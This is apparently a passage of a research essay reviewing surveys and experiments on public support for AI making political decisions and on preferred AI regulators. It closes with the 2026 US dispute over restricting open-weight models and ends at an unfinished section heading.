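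The two questions describe different owners. Verasight asked about a fund "owned by the American public", which sounds like a gift to the respondent, while CNBC asked about the federal government. CNBC also asked about companies in general. The administration was taking stakes in some companies at the time, so opponents of the president may have been objecting to those deals. Some people probably oppose government stakes in most companies but make an exception for AI companies, because they think those companies have too much power or will destroy jobs. Neither poll measured how many people would support the plan if they knew that the president would nominate the fund's commissioners.

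That detail matters to people who fear capture, because a president who gained influence over the commission might also gain influence over the country's largest AI companies. Ownership could also weaken regulation. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) objects that ownership would tie the public interest to the companies' profits and share prices. If strict safety rules reduced the fund's value, the government would lose money by enforcing them.

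Voters are almost evenly divided on whether companies or the state are the greater danger. In June 2026, 52% said big technology companies were the greater threat to the country's future and 47% said big government was, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. In 2019 the figures were 35% and 58%. This shift may have made public ownership more acceptable, but Sanders also promises people a share of the wealth that AI creates. Many supporters of his fund may want the money and have no opinion on how its commissioners should use their power.

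## Surveys and experiments on giving AI the powers of politicians

A person who thinks that every official can be bribed or captured may want AI to make public decisions instead. If the hypothesis is right, people who distrust politicians should be the most likely to want this. Pollsters have found anything from majority support to almost none, and much of the difference comes from how they asked.

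### A poll of young American voters

Two in five young voters supported government by AI in Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025). The polling company and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, surveyed 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39 by telephone and online between October 31 and November 2, 2025. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) gives the full wording of the three questions about AI:

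| Power that AI would receive | Statement before the question | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of most public policy decisions, in place of most human lawmakers | "Many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness" of officials, agencies and politicians | 41% | 49% | 10% |
| Authority to determine people's rights, including those on speech, religion and property | "Many Americans are dissatisfied with the U.S. Constitution and the Supreme Court" | 36% | 56% | 9% |
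| Control of the world's largest militaries, to reduce deaths from war | "Military conflicts continue to rage around the world" | 35% | 56% | 9% |

Each question starts with a problem and then offers AI as the only remedy. A voter who is angry with Congress can express this only by supporting the proposal, because the questions don't offer alternatives such as electing better lawmakers or limiting their powers. All three questions ask people to imagine that AI keeps improving, and none mentions a drawback, such as the difficulty of removing an AI that governs badly. These preambles probably raised support, but nobody can tell by how much, because the pollsters did not ask a random half of the sample the same questions without them.

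The preambles are an even bigger problem for testing whether distrust leads people to favour AI. The pollsters reminded respondents of unpopular politicians just before offering a replacement, which may itself have created the link. Even so, more people opposed each proposal than supported it.

Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute said many young people think institutions are "so broken, corrupt, and ineffective" that AI could hardly be worse. The survey had no question about trust, so this is a guess. The closest substitute is approval of the president, which suggests the opposite. In Rasmussen Reports' breakdown by group, 57% of those who strongly approved of President Trump supported AI control of policy, compared with 24% of those who strongly disapproved. Support was 55% among conservatives, 45% among moderates and 28% among liberals. Conservatives were also about twice as likely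 as liberals to favor letting AI determine rights (50% against 25%) or command militaries (49% against 24%), as The Washington Times (2025) noted. Voters who like the president might still distrust Congress or the civil service.

Careless answers could explain part of this pattern. In the same poll, 17% of Democrats said they strongly approved of Trump, which is hard to believe when 61% strongly disapproved. Among people who called religion very important, 48% would let an AI determine rights that include religious practice, compared with 22% of those who called it not at all important. In the published wording, "strongly approve", "very conservative" and "strongly support" are all listed first among the answers. Someone who always chose the first answer would therefore look like a conservative who strongly approves of Trump and wants AI to govern. If one respondent in ten did this, they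 would make up half of the 20% who strongly supported AI control of policy.

Some of the conservative support may be real. By summer 2026, Republicans had more confidence than Democrats that AI would act in the public interest. But that confidence would be a reason to trust AI whether or not a person distrusts officials.

### AI as an aid and AI as the final judge

Support is much lower when people consider a specific decision that AI could make about them. In the Rutgers survey of July 2026, fewer than one in ten US adults would let AI decide by itself who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or faster access to a medical procedure. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% wanted AI to have no part in it. More people would let AI assist if a human made the final decision, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole.

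Lack of experience with AI doesn't seem to explain this caution, since 72% had used at least one major AI tool and 27% used AI every day. Some Republicans must have wanted strict regulation despite being confident in AI, since most were confident in it and 57% wanted strict regulation.

The Rutgers figures don't directly contradict Rasmussen Reports' figures. Rutgers surveyed adults of all ages, while Rasmussen surveyed only voters under 40, who are more enthusiastic about AI in government. Replacing lawmakers is also a distant idea, so people may imagine it leading to better policies, whereas when asked about loans they may imagine a machine turning them down. However, a person who won't let AI decide on a single loan has probably not thought through what it would mean for AI to write the banking laws.

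### Replacing members of parliament

IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019) reported that a quarter of Europeans would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country. According to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019), the Spanish university polled 2,500 adults in January 2019 in countries including the UK, Germany and Spain.

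The headline overstated the result, because a person can favour letting an AI make important decisions without preferring AI to politicians. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) quotes the university's report, in which 25% were "somewhat or totally in favor" of letting an AI make such decisions. Diego Rubio, who directed the university's centre for the governance of change, said this attitude "probably relates to" growing mistrust of governments, according to TechCentral. But he also found the results consistent across countries and ideologies, which is surprising if mistrust explains them, because trust in government varies widely between countries.

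Two years later the share had apparently doubled. IE University's *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots* reported that 51% of Europeans supported giving parliamentary seats to algorithms. The survey covered 2,769 people in 11 countries. NBC Washington added that 75% of Chinese respondents were in favour, while 60% of Americans were opposed. In Britain, 31% were in favour, and Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) put British opposition at 69%. These add up to 100%, so the published results show no undecided respondents.

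The increase from 25% to 51% is weak evidence that opinion changed, because the university asked a different question. According to Pérez-Ortiz's *Will AI replace policymakers?*, it asked people about reducing the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm that would use people's data to maximise their interests. This combines a smaller parliament, a role for AI and a promise that the AI will serve the respondent. Someone who thinks there are too many politicians could say yes for that reason alone. The remaining members would also keep their seats, so they might outvote an AI that held only a few.

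König (2022), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, made the same point about the smaller parliament and asked a more direct question. He surveyed 1,115 Germans aged 18 to 74 about six uses of AI, from routine paperwork to making decisions that politicians would otherwise make. Average support was above the midpoint of the five-point scale only for routine paperwork. Support for replacing politicians was very low, with only about 10% of respondents scoring 3 or more, whereas IE University had found about 45% of Germans in favour of its proposal.

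König also measured political discontent. If distrust of politicians made people want AI to replace them, discontented people should have been clearly more supportive. People less satisfied with democracy were only slightly more supportive of replacing politicians with AI, as were those with less trust in institutions when he analysed that measure separately. A general feeling that politicians ignore ordinary citizens made no clear difference. He concluded that support for AI in politics was not an expression of discontent.

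Support for AI depended more on what people wanted from democracy. It was higher among those who think politicians should simply give people what they want, or should govern without interference from citizens. It was lower among those who value open disagreement and the ability to challenge decisions, and among those with a populist view of democracy, who think politicians should carry out the true will of the people as directly as possible. Populist voters are often hostile to elites, but they may see an AI that works out the best policy by itself as another elite.

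### A direct test in Britain and Japan

Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, come closest to an adequate test of the hypothesis. In November 2024 they asked people in Britain and Japan how much they supported "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" and, separately, AI helping members of parliament to make better decisions. They also measured trust in government and fear of AI. Their main analysis covers the 990 Britons and 2,117 Japanese who answered every question.

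| | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Average support for AI helping politicians (1 to 5) | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| Average support for AI deciding for politicians (1 to 5) | 1.40 | 2.21 |
| Change in support for AI deciding, for each extra point of trust in government (1 to 7) | −0.01, which could be chance | +0.03 |

The last row comes from an analysis that controls for fear of AI, belief in its benefits, age, education and several other variables. In the equation *U* = *a* + *bD* + *cW*, where *D* is distrust and *W* is worry, *b* was about zero in Britain and slightly negative in Japan. Going from complete trust to complete distrust would lower a Japanese respondent's support by about 0.2 points, a small effect in the opposite direction from the hypothesis's prediction.

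The averages could hide a small group of people who distrust the government and are enthusiastic about letting AI decide, especially in Britain, where nearly four in five people gave the lowest possible answer. The survey was also not an experiment, so other differences between trusting and distrustful people may have affected the results. Still, in both countries, people who were afraid of AI were less willing to let it decide, and people who distrusted the government were not more willing.

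One possible reason is that people may expect ministers to choose the AI system, pay for it and use it for their own ends, and so don't see it as an alternative to the government. Distrust of ministers would then be a reason to oppose it. *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI* (Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 8,806 people in six European countries, found that people with more political trust, especially trust in the EU, had more positive views of AI. This fits the explanation, although the study concerned AI in general.

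Britons on the political right were more willing than those on the left to let AI make politicians' decisions. This gives some support to the American poll's finding of conservative enthusiasm, but the researchers found no clear difference between left and right in Japan.

### Trusting a chatbot more than a representative

The figures in the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* (2025) look much more favourable to the hypothesis. The report summarises seven rounds of questions and online discussion about AI with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. It reports that 58% trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and that only family doctors and public research institutions rank above chatbots for trust.

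Trusting a chatbot more than a politician is different from wanting it to govern. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that 38% of the 1,058 participants in one round said AI would make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives. If the 58% who trust chatbots more than their representatives are from the same population, at least 20% of people have that trust without thinking AI would decide better. The 38% had not agreed to give AI any legal power, and might want a politician to ask a chatbot for advice, as many people do themselves.

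The project asked whether chatbots act in people's best interests. Users have some evidence about this from their own chats, where a chatbot answers at once, usually politely, and helps with the user's problem. Politicians have to divide a limited budget among people who want different things, so they disappoint many of them, and an AI with the same job would have to disappoint people too.

Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* describes the gap differently, as "thirty percent more people" trusting their chatbot than their representative. Comparing these two totals can't show whether the people who trust chatbots are the ones who distrust politicians. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that slightly more people in each of three rounds in 2025 thought AI could decide better than their representatives, but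 it does not compare people who trust politicians with people who don't.

The participants were probably unusually keen on AI, and so more likely to say they trust it. About 43% used it for emotional support at least once a week, which seems far too high to be true of the world's adults.

### Experiments that change who decides

Starke and Lünich tested how people react to the same decision when different authorities make it. In April 2019, 572 members of a German online panel of unpaid volunteers read a short text about how the EU divides its annual budget. Everyone saw the same chart of spending. At random, the text ended by saying that EU politicians had made the decision alone, that AI had made it alone, or that politicians had passed a budget suggested by AI. Participants then rated the process and the result on five-point scales. The table gives the approximate change in points compared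 with politicians deciding alone:

| What participants rated | AI alone | AI suggests, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Whether citizens could influence the decision | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Whether the process was fair and appropriate | −0.35 | No clear difference |
| Whether the budget would achieve its goals | −0.22 | No clear difference |
| Whether they accepted the decision | −0.35 | No clear difference |

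The researchers had expected AI to score better than politicians on achieving goals, but it scored worse. The budget was the same whoever decided it, so AI's lower ratings were due to who made the decision. Participants thought the EU gave citizens very little influence even when politicians decided, rating it only 1.90 out of 5, and they expected citizens to have even less under AI.

The sample was small and well educated, and AI has improved greatly since 2019, so people might now trust its budgets more. The lack of influence is harder to fix with better AI, because voters can't remove an AI at the next election unless somebody has the power to replace it. Starke and Lünich did not report whether participants who distrusted the EU reacted differently.

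In a later experiment, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) asked 1,198 people about tax, welfare and bail decisions. Descriptions of AI that stressed its efficiency raised trust in the government but made people feel less in control. When the descriptions explained that officials might come to depend on AI, or that citizens might be unable to understand or challenge its decisions, both trust and the feeling of control fell. Overall, 49% of answers favoured less AI in government and 19% favoured more, but more than half of all answers came after a description of such risks.

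These participants had little trust in their government, averaging 3.0 on a seven-point scale. They also tended to agree that "anonymous forces" beyond their control made the decisions that affected their lives. People who believe this may see AI as another such force.

The best experimental evidence for the hypothesis comes from *Ad Machina* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel 2025). In the summer of 2024, the researchers asked about 2,500 Americans whether AI should set the base interest rate in place of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Trump, a Republican, had appointed the bank's chair, Jerome Powell, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, had reappointed him. The researchers could therefore truthfully tell some people that a president of their own party had appointed Powell, and others that a president of the other party had. Support for AI was higher among those told that the other party's president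 had appointed him.

Among people whose view of Powell changed because of the information, coming to see him as the other side's appointee increased support for AI by more than 45%. This estimate excludes people who ignored the information or already had a fixed opinion of him, so the effect on the whole public would be smaller. But because the fact each person received was chosen at random, a general dislike of authority can't explain the difference.

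The result suggests that some people would use AI to guard against control by their political opponents. It doesn't show that they want AI in general, since many might prefer an official from their own party to either Powell or a machine. This support could also move from one party's voters to the other's whenever the presidency changes parties. Setting interest rates also suits AI unusually well, because the central bank has fairly clear goals, plenty of data and no elected members. People who would let AI set rates may still refuse to let it decide who goes to prison.

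Rasmussen Reports found the opposite pattern in a poll a year later, in which Trump's strongest opponents were the least willing to let AI make policy. This could be because the experiment linked a single human decision-maker to a rival party, while the poll question was about taking power from lawmakers of both parties. Trump's opponents may also have expected his administration to choose the AI.

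### The developer behind the machine

The developer of an AI that makes policy would decide what to train it on and which goals to give it, and anyone able to update it could change its decisions. A voter who wants AI to replace corrupt politicians might therefore be giving power to a technology company, or to the officials who hire it. Neither Rasmussen Reports nor IE University named a developer in its questions, so respondents could imagine a neutral machine that nobody owned.

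In the Collective Intelligence Project's 2025 index, 55% of respondents trusted AI chatbots and about 34% trusted AI companies, so at least about 21% trusted the chatbots but not the companies. These people may have forgotten that the companies shape what chatbots say, or they may think companies behave well enough when they want to keep customers. A company whose AI governed a country would have much more to gain from changing the AI's advice.

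The European figures from 2021 contain a similar tension. More than 65% of Europeans wanted a special tax on technology companies and 51% would give parliamentary seats to AI, so at least 16% wanted both. Taxing a company is compatible with using its products, but it's unclear whether these people had considered who would build the AI.

In a 2023 British conjoint experiment by Horvath and colleagues, cited by Pickering and colleagues, people were less willing to accept AI in public services if private companies were involved. They were more willing if the AI was accurate and transparent and gave them a way to appeal. An appeal needs somebody with the authority to overrule the AI, so these people wanted to keep a human controller.

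People may also assume that politicians stay involved even when a text says otherwise. Starke and Lünich asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how large a role politicians had played in the budget decision. The average was 4.45 when politicians decided alone and still 2.63 when AI did. Some participants may have reasoned that politicians must have chosen the AI or set its goals. If so, they were not judging a decision they saw as free of human control, and their low ratings could partly reflect distrust of the people they thought were behind the AI.

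A pollster could test whether distrustful people want an AI that nobody controls by telling random groups that a company, the government, an independent board or nobody could change the AI's goals, and telling another group nothing about who could. If distrustful people supported AI only in the group told nothing, they probably overlooked the developer's control. If they supported it most when nobody could change its goals, they would be accepting something close to the philosophical proposal for an AI outside anyone's command, including the risk that no one could correct its mistakes.

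## Experiments on which kinds of AI regulation people accept

People who distrust the likely controllers of AI may still accept rules, depending on which institution writes them or what purpose they serve. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with a conjoint experiment on 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They recruited participants from online panels in December 2025, with quotas for age, gender and education.

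### How the experiment worked

Participants compared proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Before each topic they read a short text that gave its benefits and risks about equal space. They then saw three pairs of proposals on that topic, so nine pairs in all. One pair looked like this:

| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The regulation would strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
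| Its developers would be | government authorities | technology firms |
| It would regulate AI at the | national level | international level |

The two proposals in a pair were never identical. Participants picked the one they preferred and then rated each from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

The introduction described the option for technology firms as "private self-regulation", which is close to AI without binding rules. No proposal involved open-weight models or left AI without any regulation.

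### Purpose mattered more than the regulator

People chose proposals for safety about 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation. They favoured government over firms, and international over national rules, by only about 3 points each.

These gaps understate people's preferences because the two proposals shared any given feature about 43% of the time, and a shared feature can't affect the choice. The results imply that people chose the proposal aimed at safety about 61% of the time when the proposals differed in purpose, but chose the one with rules written by the government only about 52% or 53% of the time when they differed in who would write the rules.

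Many people would therefore accept a regulator they like less if it put safety first. By the published estimates, people would choose national safety rules written by firms about 53% of the time, and national rules written by the government to promote innovation about 44% of the time.

The preference for government was also unstable. It was 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third topics people considered than in the first, so they apparently had almost no preference at first. They had no clear preference on the workplace, but favoured government by about 5 points in policing and 3 in warfare. People with high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job preferred government by about 9 points more than people with none of these. Support for government control among the wider public may therefore be weaker than the average suggests.

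Preferences differed considerably between countries. The table shows how many percentage points more often people chose the first option than the second. A minus sign means they chose the second more often, and an asterisk marks a gap that could be due to chance.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
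| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |

Careless answers probably shrank some of these gaps. About 39% of participants failed an attention check, including more than half of those in India. Preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

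### Trust did not predict support for regulation

Before they saw any proposals, participants rated how far they agreed that AI "requires regulation". The average was 5.3 out of 7, ranging from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China. Lundgren and Tallberg then examined how people who agreed more strongly differed from the others. They controlled for how risky people thought AI was, as well as for age, education, income, country and several other variables, so their analysis comes close to the comparison needed to test the hypothesis.

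| Comparison | Difference in support for regulation (7-point scale) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High rather than low trust in government | +0.12 | −0.03 to +0.28 |
| High rather than low trust in technology firms | +0.13 | −0.02 to +0.29 |
| Seeing AI mainly as a risk rather than an opportunity | +0.63 | +0.49 to +0.78 |

Neither kind of trust had a clear effect. This is evidence against the hypothesis, because if it were true, people who distrust the government should be less willing to see AI regulated. They may be slightly less willing, but the difference is unlikely to exceed about 0.3 points, less than half the estimated effect of seeing AI as a risk.

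The result also counts against the rival view that distrust increases demand for control. People who distrust technology firms did not support regulation more, although they have an obvious reason to want rules for those firms. When the researchers counted only whether people agreed or not, those with high trust in firms had about 30% higher odds of agreeing that AI needs regulation. Czeglédi's account of other industries therefore holds here for trust in government but not for trust in companies. The experiment can't test the theory of Aghion and colleagues, which concerns distrust of other people, because the researchers asked about that in the survey but left it out of their analysis.

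The hypothesis is mainly about people who distrust every controller. Adding the two estimates suggests that someone with low trust in both government and firms would score about a quarter of a point lower than someone with high trust in both. Lundgren and Tallberg did not test this combined difference. Even if it is real, most people with low trust in both would still agree that AI needs regulation.

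Trust seemed to affect whom people wanted as a regulator. People with more confidence in the government had a stronger preference for government rules over self-regulation. Those with more confidence in technology companies had a weaker preference, though even they slightly favored government rules. Distrust may therefore have more effect on which controller people want than on whether they want one. The researchers made several of these comparisons without planning them in advance, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

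### Why the result is not decisive

Almost anyone can agree that AI "requires regulation". Howard could agree because he would hold people liable for harm they do with AI models, and an executive who thinks companies should write their own rules could agree too. A question this broad can therefore miss even a strong preference for uncontrolled AI.

The study also measured trust broadly, by asking participants about their confidence in the government in general. Some people may trust their government with hospitals but not with AI. Participants answered after comparing nine pairs of proposals, which may have affected their answers. Since the experiment varied the proposals but not people's trust, it can't show what would happen if trust fell.

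The average may also hide the opposite effects of distrust that Pitlik and Rode's work suggests.

Studies with narrower questions do find some link between distrust and weaker support for rules:

- In Germany, König, Wurster and Siewert (2023), in *Sustainability challenges of artificial intelligence and Citizens' regulatory preferences*, asked about different strengths of regulation. People with little trust in national institutions leaned towards no regulation or voluntary rules, according to a summary by Miranda Olivares, Plaza-Colodro and colleagues (2026), in *Citizens’ Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Spain*.
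- In Spain, Miranda Olivares and colleagues surveyed 1,269 people in April 2025. Those who trusted the European Parliament more were more supportive of regulating AI, while trust in the Spanish parliament made no clear difference.
- In the United States, Sentience Institute's *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds* used a 2023 survey that asked about slowing AI development and banning advanced AI. People who trusted the government more were more in favour of regulation.

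The Spanish result suggests why general trust in government may be a poor predictor. The European Union wrote the AI Act, so Spaniards who distrust the European Parliament distrust one of the institutions that make the rules. But moving from no trust in the European Parliament to complete trust raised support by only about 1 point on a scale from 0 to 10, and the analysis did not control for worry about AI.

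These studies partly support the hypothesis, because people who distrust a particular regulator may be less willing to give it power. They don't show that such people want open-weight models or AI that nobody can restrict, and some may want a different regulator. In Spain, for instance, support for regulating AI was higher among people who would rather have experts than the government make decisions.

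### Do weak states push people towards companies?

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to private authority where the state is poorly equipped to govern complex technology. They point to Brazil and South Africa, which have smaller AI industries than the other five countries. If so, people could prefer self-regulation because they distrust the state's competence, even if they don't fear capture.

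The evidence for this explanation is thin. South Africa's preference for firms could be due to chance, so it rests mostly on a gap of less than 3 points in Brazil. Both countries leaned towards firms for AI in the workplace but not in policing or warfare. A weak state should be a problem in all three areas, so people may have thought that companies know more about workplaces. India, the poorest country in the sample, had no clear preference.

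Participants' relative trust in companies and government may be a better explanation than the state's technical ability. Participants generally trusted technology companies more than their government, especially in South Africa and India. But this explanation also fits India poorly, because participants there showed no clear preference.

Brazilians' slight preference for firms is compatible with wanting the government to restrict them. In April 2025, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, surveyed several countries, including Brazil and South Africa, and found that citizens did not want technology firms to be free of government restrictions. Someone might want firms to draft the technical rules because they understand the systems, and still expect the government to punish violations. The conjoint experiment didn't offer that combination, so it may overstate people's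 willingness to leave firms alone.

### Experiments that vary the regulator

The experiment also left out possible regulators other than government and firms, such as independent experts, whom 71% of Americans trusted on AI in Fathom's spring 2026 poll.

Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, offered respondents a wider choice of controllers. In summer 2024 they asked 45,135 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China to compare proposals for international agreements on AI. The proposals varied in how many countries would join, how countries would enforce the agreement, which problems it would cover, and who would write it: the United Nations, the European Union, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together.

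People preferred agreements with many members, some form of enforcement and the United Nations in the lead. An agreement that nobody would enforce, which is close to AI without binding rules, was less popular. People who feared a captured international body could have chosen this option as the safest, so its low support suggests that few had this fear or acted on it. The researchers did not compare people who trusted international institutions with people who didn't.

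Every proposal in the earlier experiment was international, so participants could not choose rules made by their own country alone. This may explain why that experiment found a preference for the United Nations while the later one found Chinese support for national rules. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) found that Americans and Chinese trusted their own government most on AI and the rival government least. If their own government can't be in charge, both groups may prefer the United Nations because it keeps the rival out. Their distrust would then be a reason to want a neutral controller.

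In *Which Agency to Regulate AI?*, Rozas and Pérez-Durán showed 1,200 people in Spain different versions of a European AI agency and asked which they trusted more. The versions differed in how the agency represented member states, which outside groups took part in its management board and ethics committee, and whether its decisions were binding. The experiment can show how to build an agency that people distrust less, but not whether those who still distrust it would prefer no agency.

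Research on regulators outside AI suggests that competence may matter more than political independence. *What drives trust in regulatory agencies* tested 752 politicians, officials, lobbyists and other decision-makers in six countries. A regulator's performance affected how much they trusted it, but whether it was national or European made no difference. In the American experiments in *Legitimizing Agencies*, expertise made agencies seem more legitimate, but involvement by the president had no consistent effect. If people think about AI the same way, hiring better scientists may reassure more of them than cutting a regulator's ties to the president. However, an agency that controls advanced AI would have far more power than most agencies, so its independence may matter more.

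Other researchers have varied what people know about AI itself. In *Who, why, and when to regulate AI?*, Abendroth-Dias randomly assigned 1,310 people in Europe and the United States to read about disinformation, job losses or children's safety online. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that only 12.4% used survey experiments.

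### The experiment still missing

No published experiment seems to have given people information about capture at random and then offered them uncontrolled AI as an alternative.

The wording of the uncontrolled option would matter in such an experiment, as a poll by the research organisation RAND illustrates. In spring 2025, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*) asked 2,000 US adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. The answers included the US government, private firms, two kinds of partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above", which was the most common choice.

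The researchers interpret "none of the above" as no opinion, but it could also mean that a person trusts nobody. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous but expects every overseer to abuse their power would not say that oversight is unnecessary, yet might support open-weight models as a hedge. A survey option meant to capture this view should therefore say who could run the AI, without claiming that oversight is unnecessary.

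*Demand for Anti-Trust* (Perez-Truglia and Yusof, 2026), a registered experiment on competition law, is a useful model for experiments on AI regulation. The researchers randomly assign Americans to one of five recent cases, including ones against Google, Apple and Meta. Some participants get no further information, while others read one of four messages about the case. The researchers then measure support for enforcing the law.

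An experiment on AI could replace those messages with true stories about regulators. It would need at least two kinds of story, because people mean different things by capture. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, 17 experts on AI policy worried mainly that companies would use their influence to get weak rules, lopsided rules or none. Howard fears almost the reverse, that a faction will seize an agency with too much power. The experiment could therefore assign people at random to one of three texts of equal length:

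1. An account of how the US agency that supervised offshore oil drilling became too close to the industry, with some of its staff accepting gifts from oil companies.
2. An account of how a unit of the US tax service under President Nixon kept files on thousands of activists and political groups.
3. A neutral history of a regulator, with no mention of capture.

The story about the oil industry could lower trust in companies as well as regulators, so it might increase demand for control even if fear of capture reduces that demand. The story about the tax service has less of this problem because it involves no company.

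Researchers should measure trust and worry about AI about a week before the experiment, to avoid order effects. After reading the text, participants would estimate the chance that somebody would capture an AI agency, which would show whether the text had changed their expectations. They would then choose between open access to the most powerful models, a licensing agency and a temporary ban. A randomly selected half would also have the option of divided control.

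Suppose 10% of people who read the neutral history choose open access. If the story about the tax service raises this to 15% when the only possible controller is a single agency, but has no effect when people can choose divided control, then fear of capture makes some people want open access as a hedge. If support rises by 5 points in both cases, those people probably distrust any institution. If people believe the story but make the same choices, they may think AI itself is the greater danger, or they may overlook government failure, as Czeglédi suggests.

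Researchers would need about 5,000 people to detect the first of these patterns reliably, about a third of the number that Lundgren and Tallberg recruited. Half would read the tax story and half the neutral history, and half of each set of readers would have the option of divided control, which makes four groups of about 1,250. Testing the oil story as well would take another 2,500 people.

Researchers could get a partial answer sooner from the data Lundgren and Tallberg already have. Participants who disliked both proposals in a pair could rate both below 4, the midpoint of the scale. Anyone who did this for all nine pairs rejected every kind of regulation they were offered. If these people are unusually distrustful and no less worried about AI than others, the hypothesis would gain some support. However, some may have rejected the proposals because they wanted a ban.

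## Political evidence: the 2026 dispute over open-weight models

Unlike surveys, a political dispute can show what people do when an option is under threat. In the summer of 2026 the US government considered restricting open-weight models, especially Chinese ones, so anyone who valued such models as protection against capture had a reason to object. Much of the technology industry did, but there is little sign that the wider public joined in.

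### From a licence order to talk of a ban

The government's most disruptive decision that summer concerned closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers. The shutdown was temporary, but businesses that had built products on these models now knew they could lose access overnight.

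A week later, Lambert and Xu warned in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (2026) that officials might restrict open models next. The threat of restrictions grew after July 16, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3. Even sceptics rated it "pretty much on par" with the best public models from early 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026).

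*The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, July 20, 2026) reported that officials were reviving ideas the administration had dropped in 2025. One was to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would effectively stop American companies from using their models without a licence. Another was to let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. An article in Just Security lists three more options: emergency powers to restrict transactions, disclosure requirements, and warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators.

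Officials justified these ideas partly by accusing Moonshot of large-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). The complaint was about theft, so it would apply equally to a closed Chinese model. Moonshot did not plan to publish Kimi K3's weights until July 27.

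### The letters and Anthropic's statement

That summer, nearly 200 startups in the Little Tech Association wrote to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials to oppose a ban on Chinese open models. According to The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration*, they asked for targeted safeguards and warned that broad restrictions would cripple the next generation of American startups.

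A larger campaign began on July 24 with Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, which hosts open models. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". The letter does not mention China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of the first signatories sold access to any of the most advanced closed models.

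Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the weekend. Two days before it appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that OpenAI was warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI may have been consistent, because a company can think open models are risky and still oppose a ban. By August 3, more than 270 companies and organisations, including Amazon, had signed, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

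Anthropic did not sign. On July 27 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement on the website of Anthropic, saying that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and proposed three measures:

1. The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling.
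2. It should act against distillation on an industrial scale.
3. All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo compulsory safety tests before release.

Amodei's greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. Whether that government published the weights would make no difference, since it could train its most dangerous model in secret. His second fear was that people would use AI for cyber or biological attacks. He thought open weights might be more dangerous in this case, but stopping legitimate American businesses from using them would not help, because those businesses were unlikely to be the attackers.

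### What the government did

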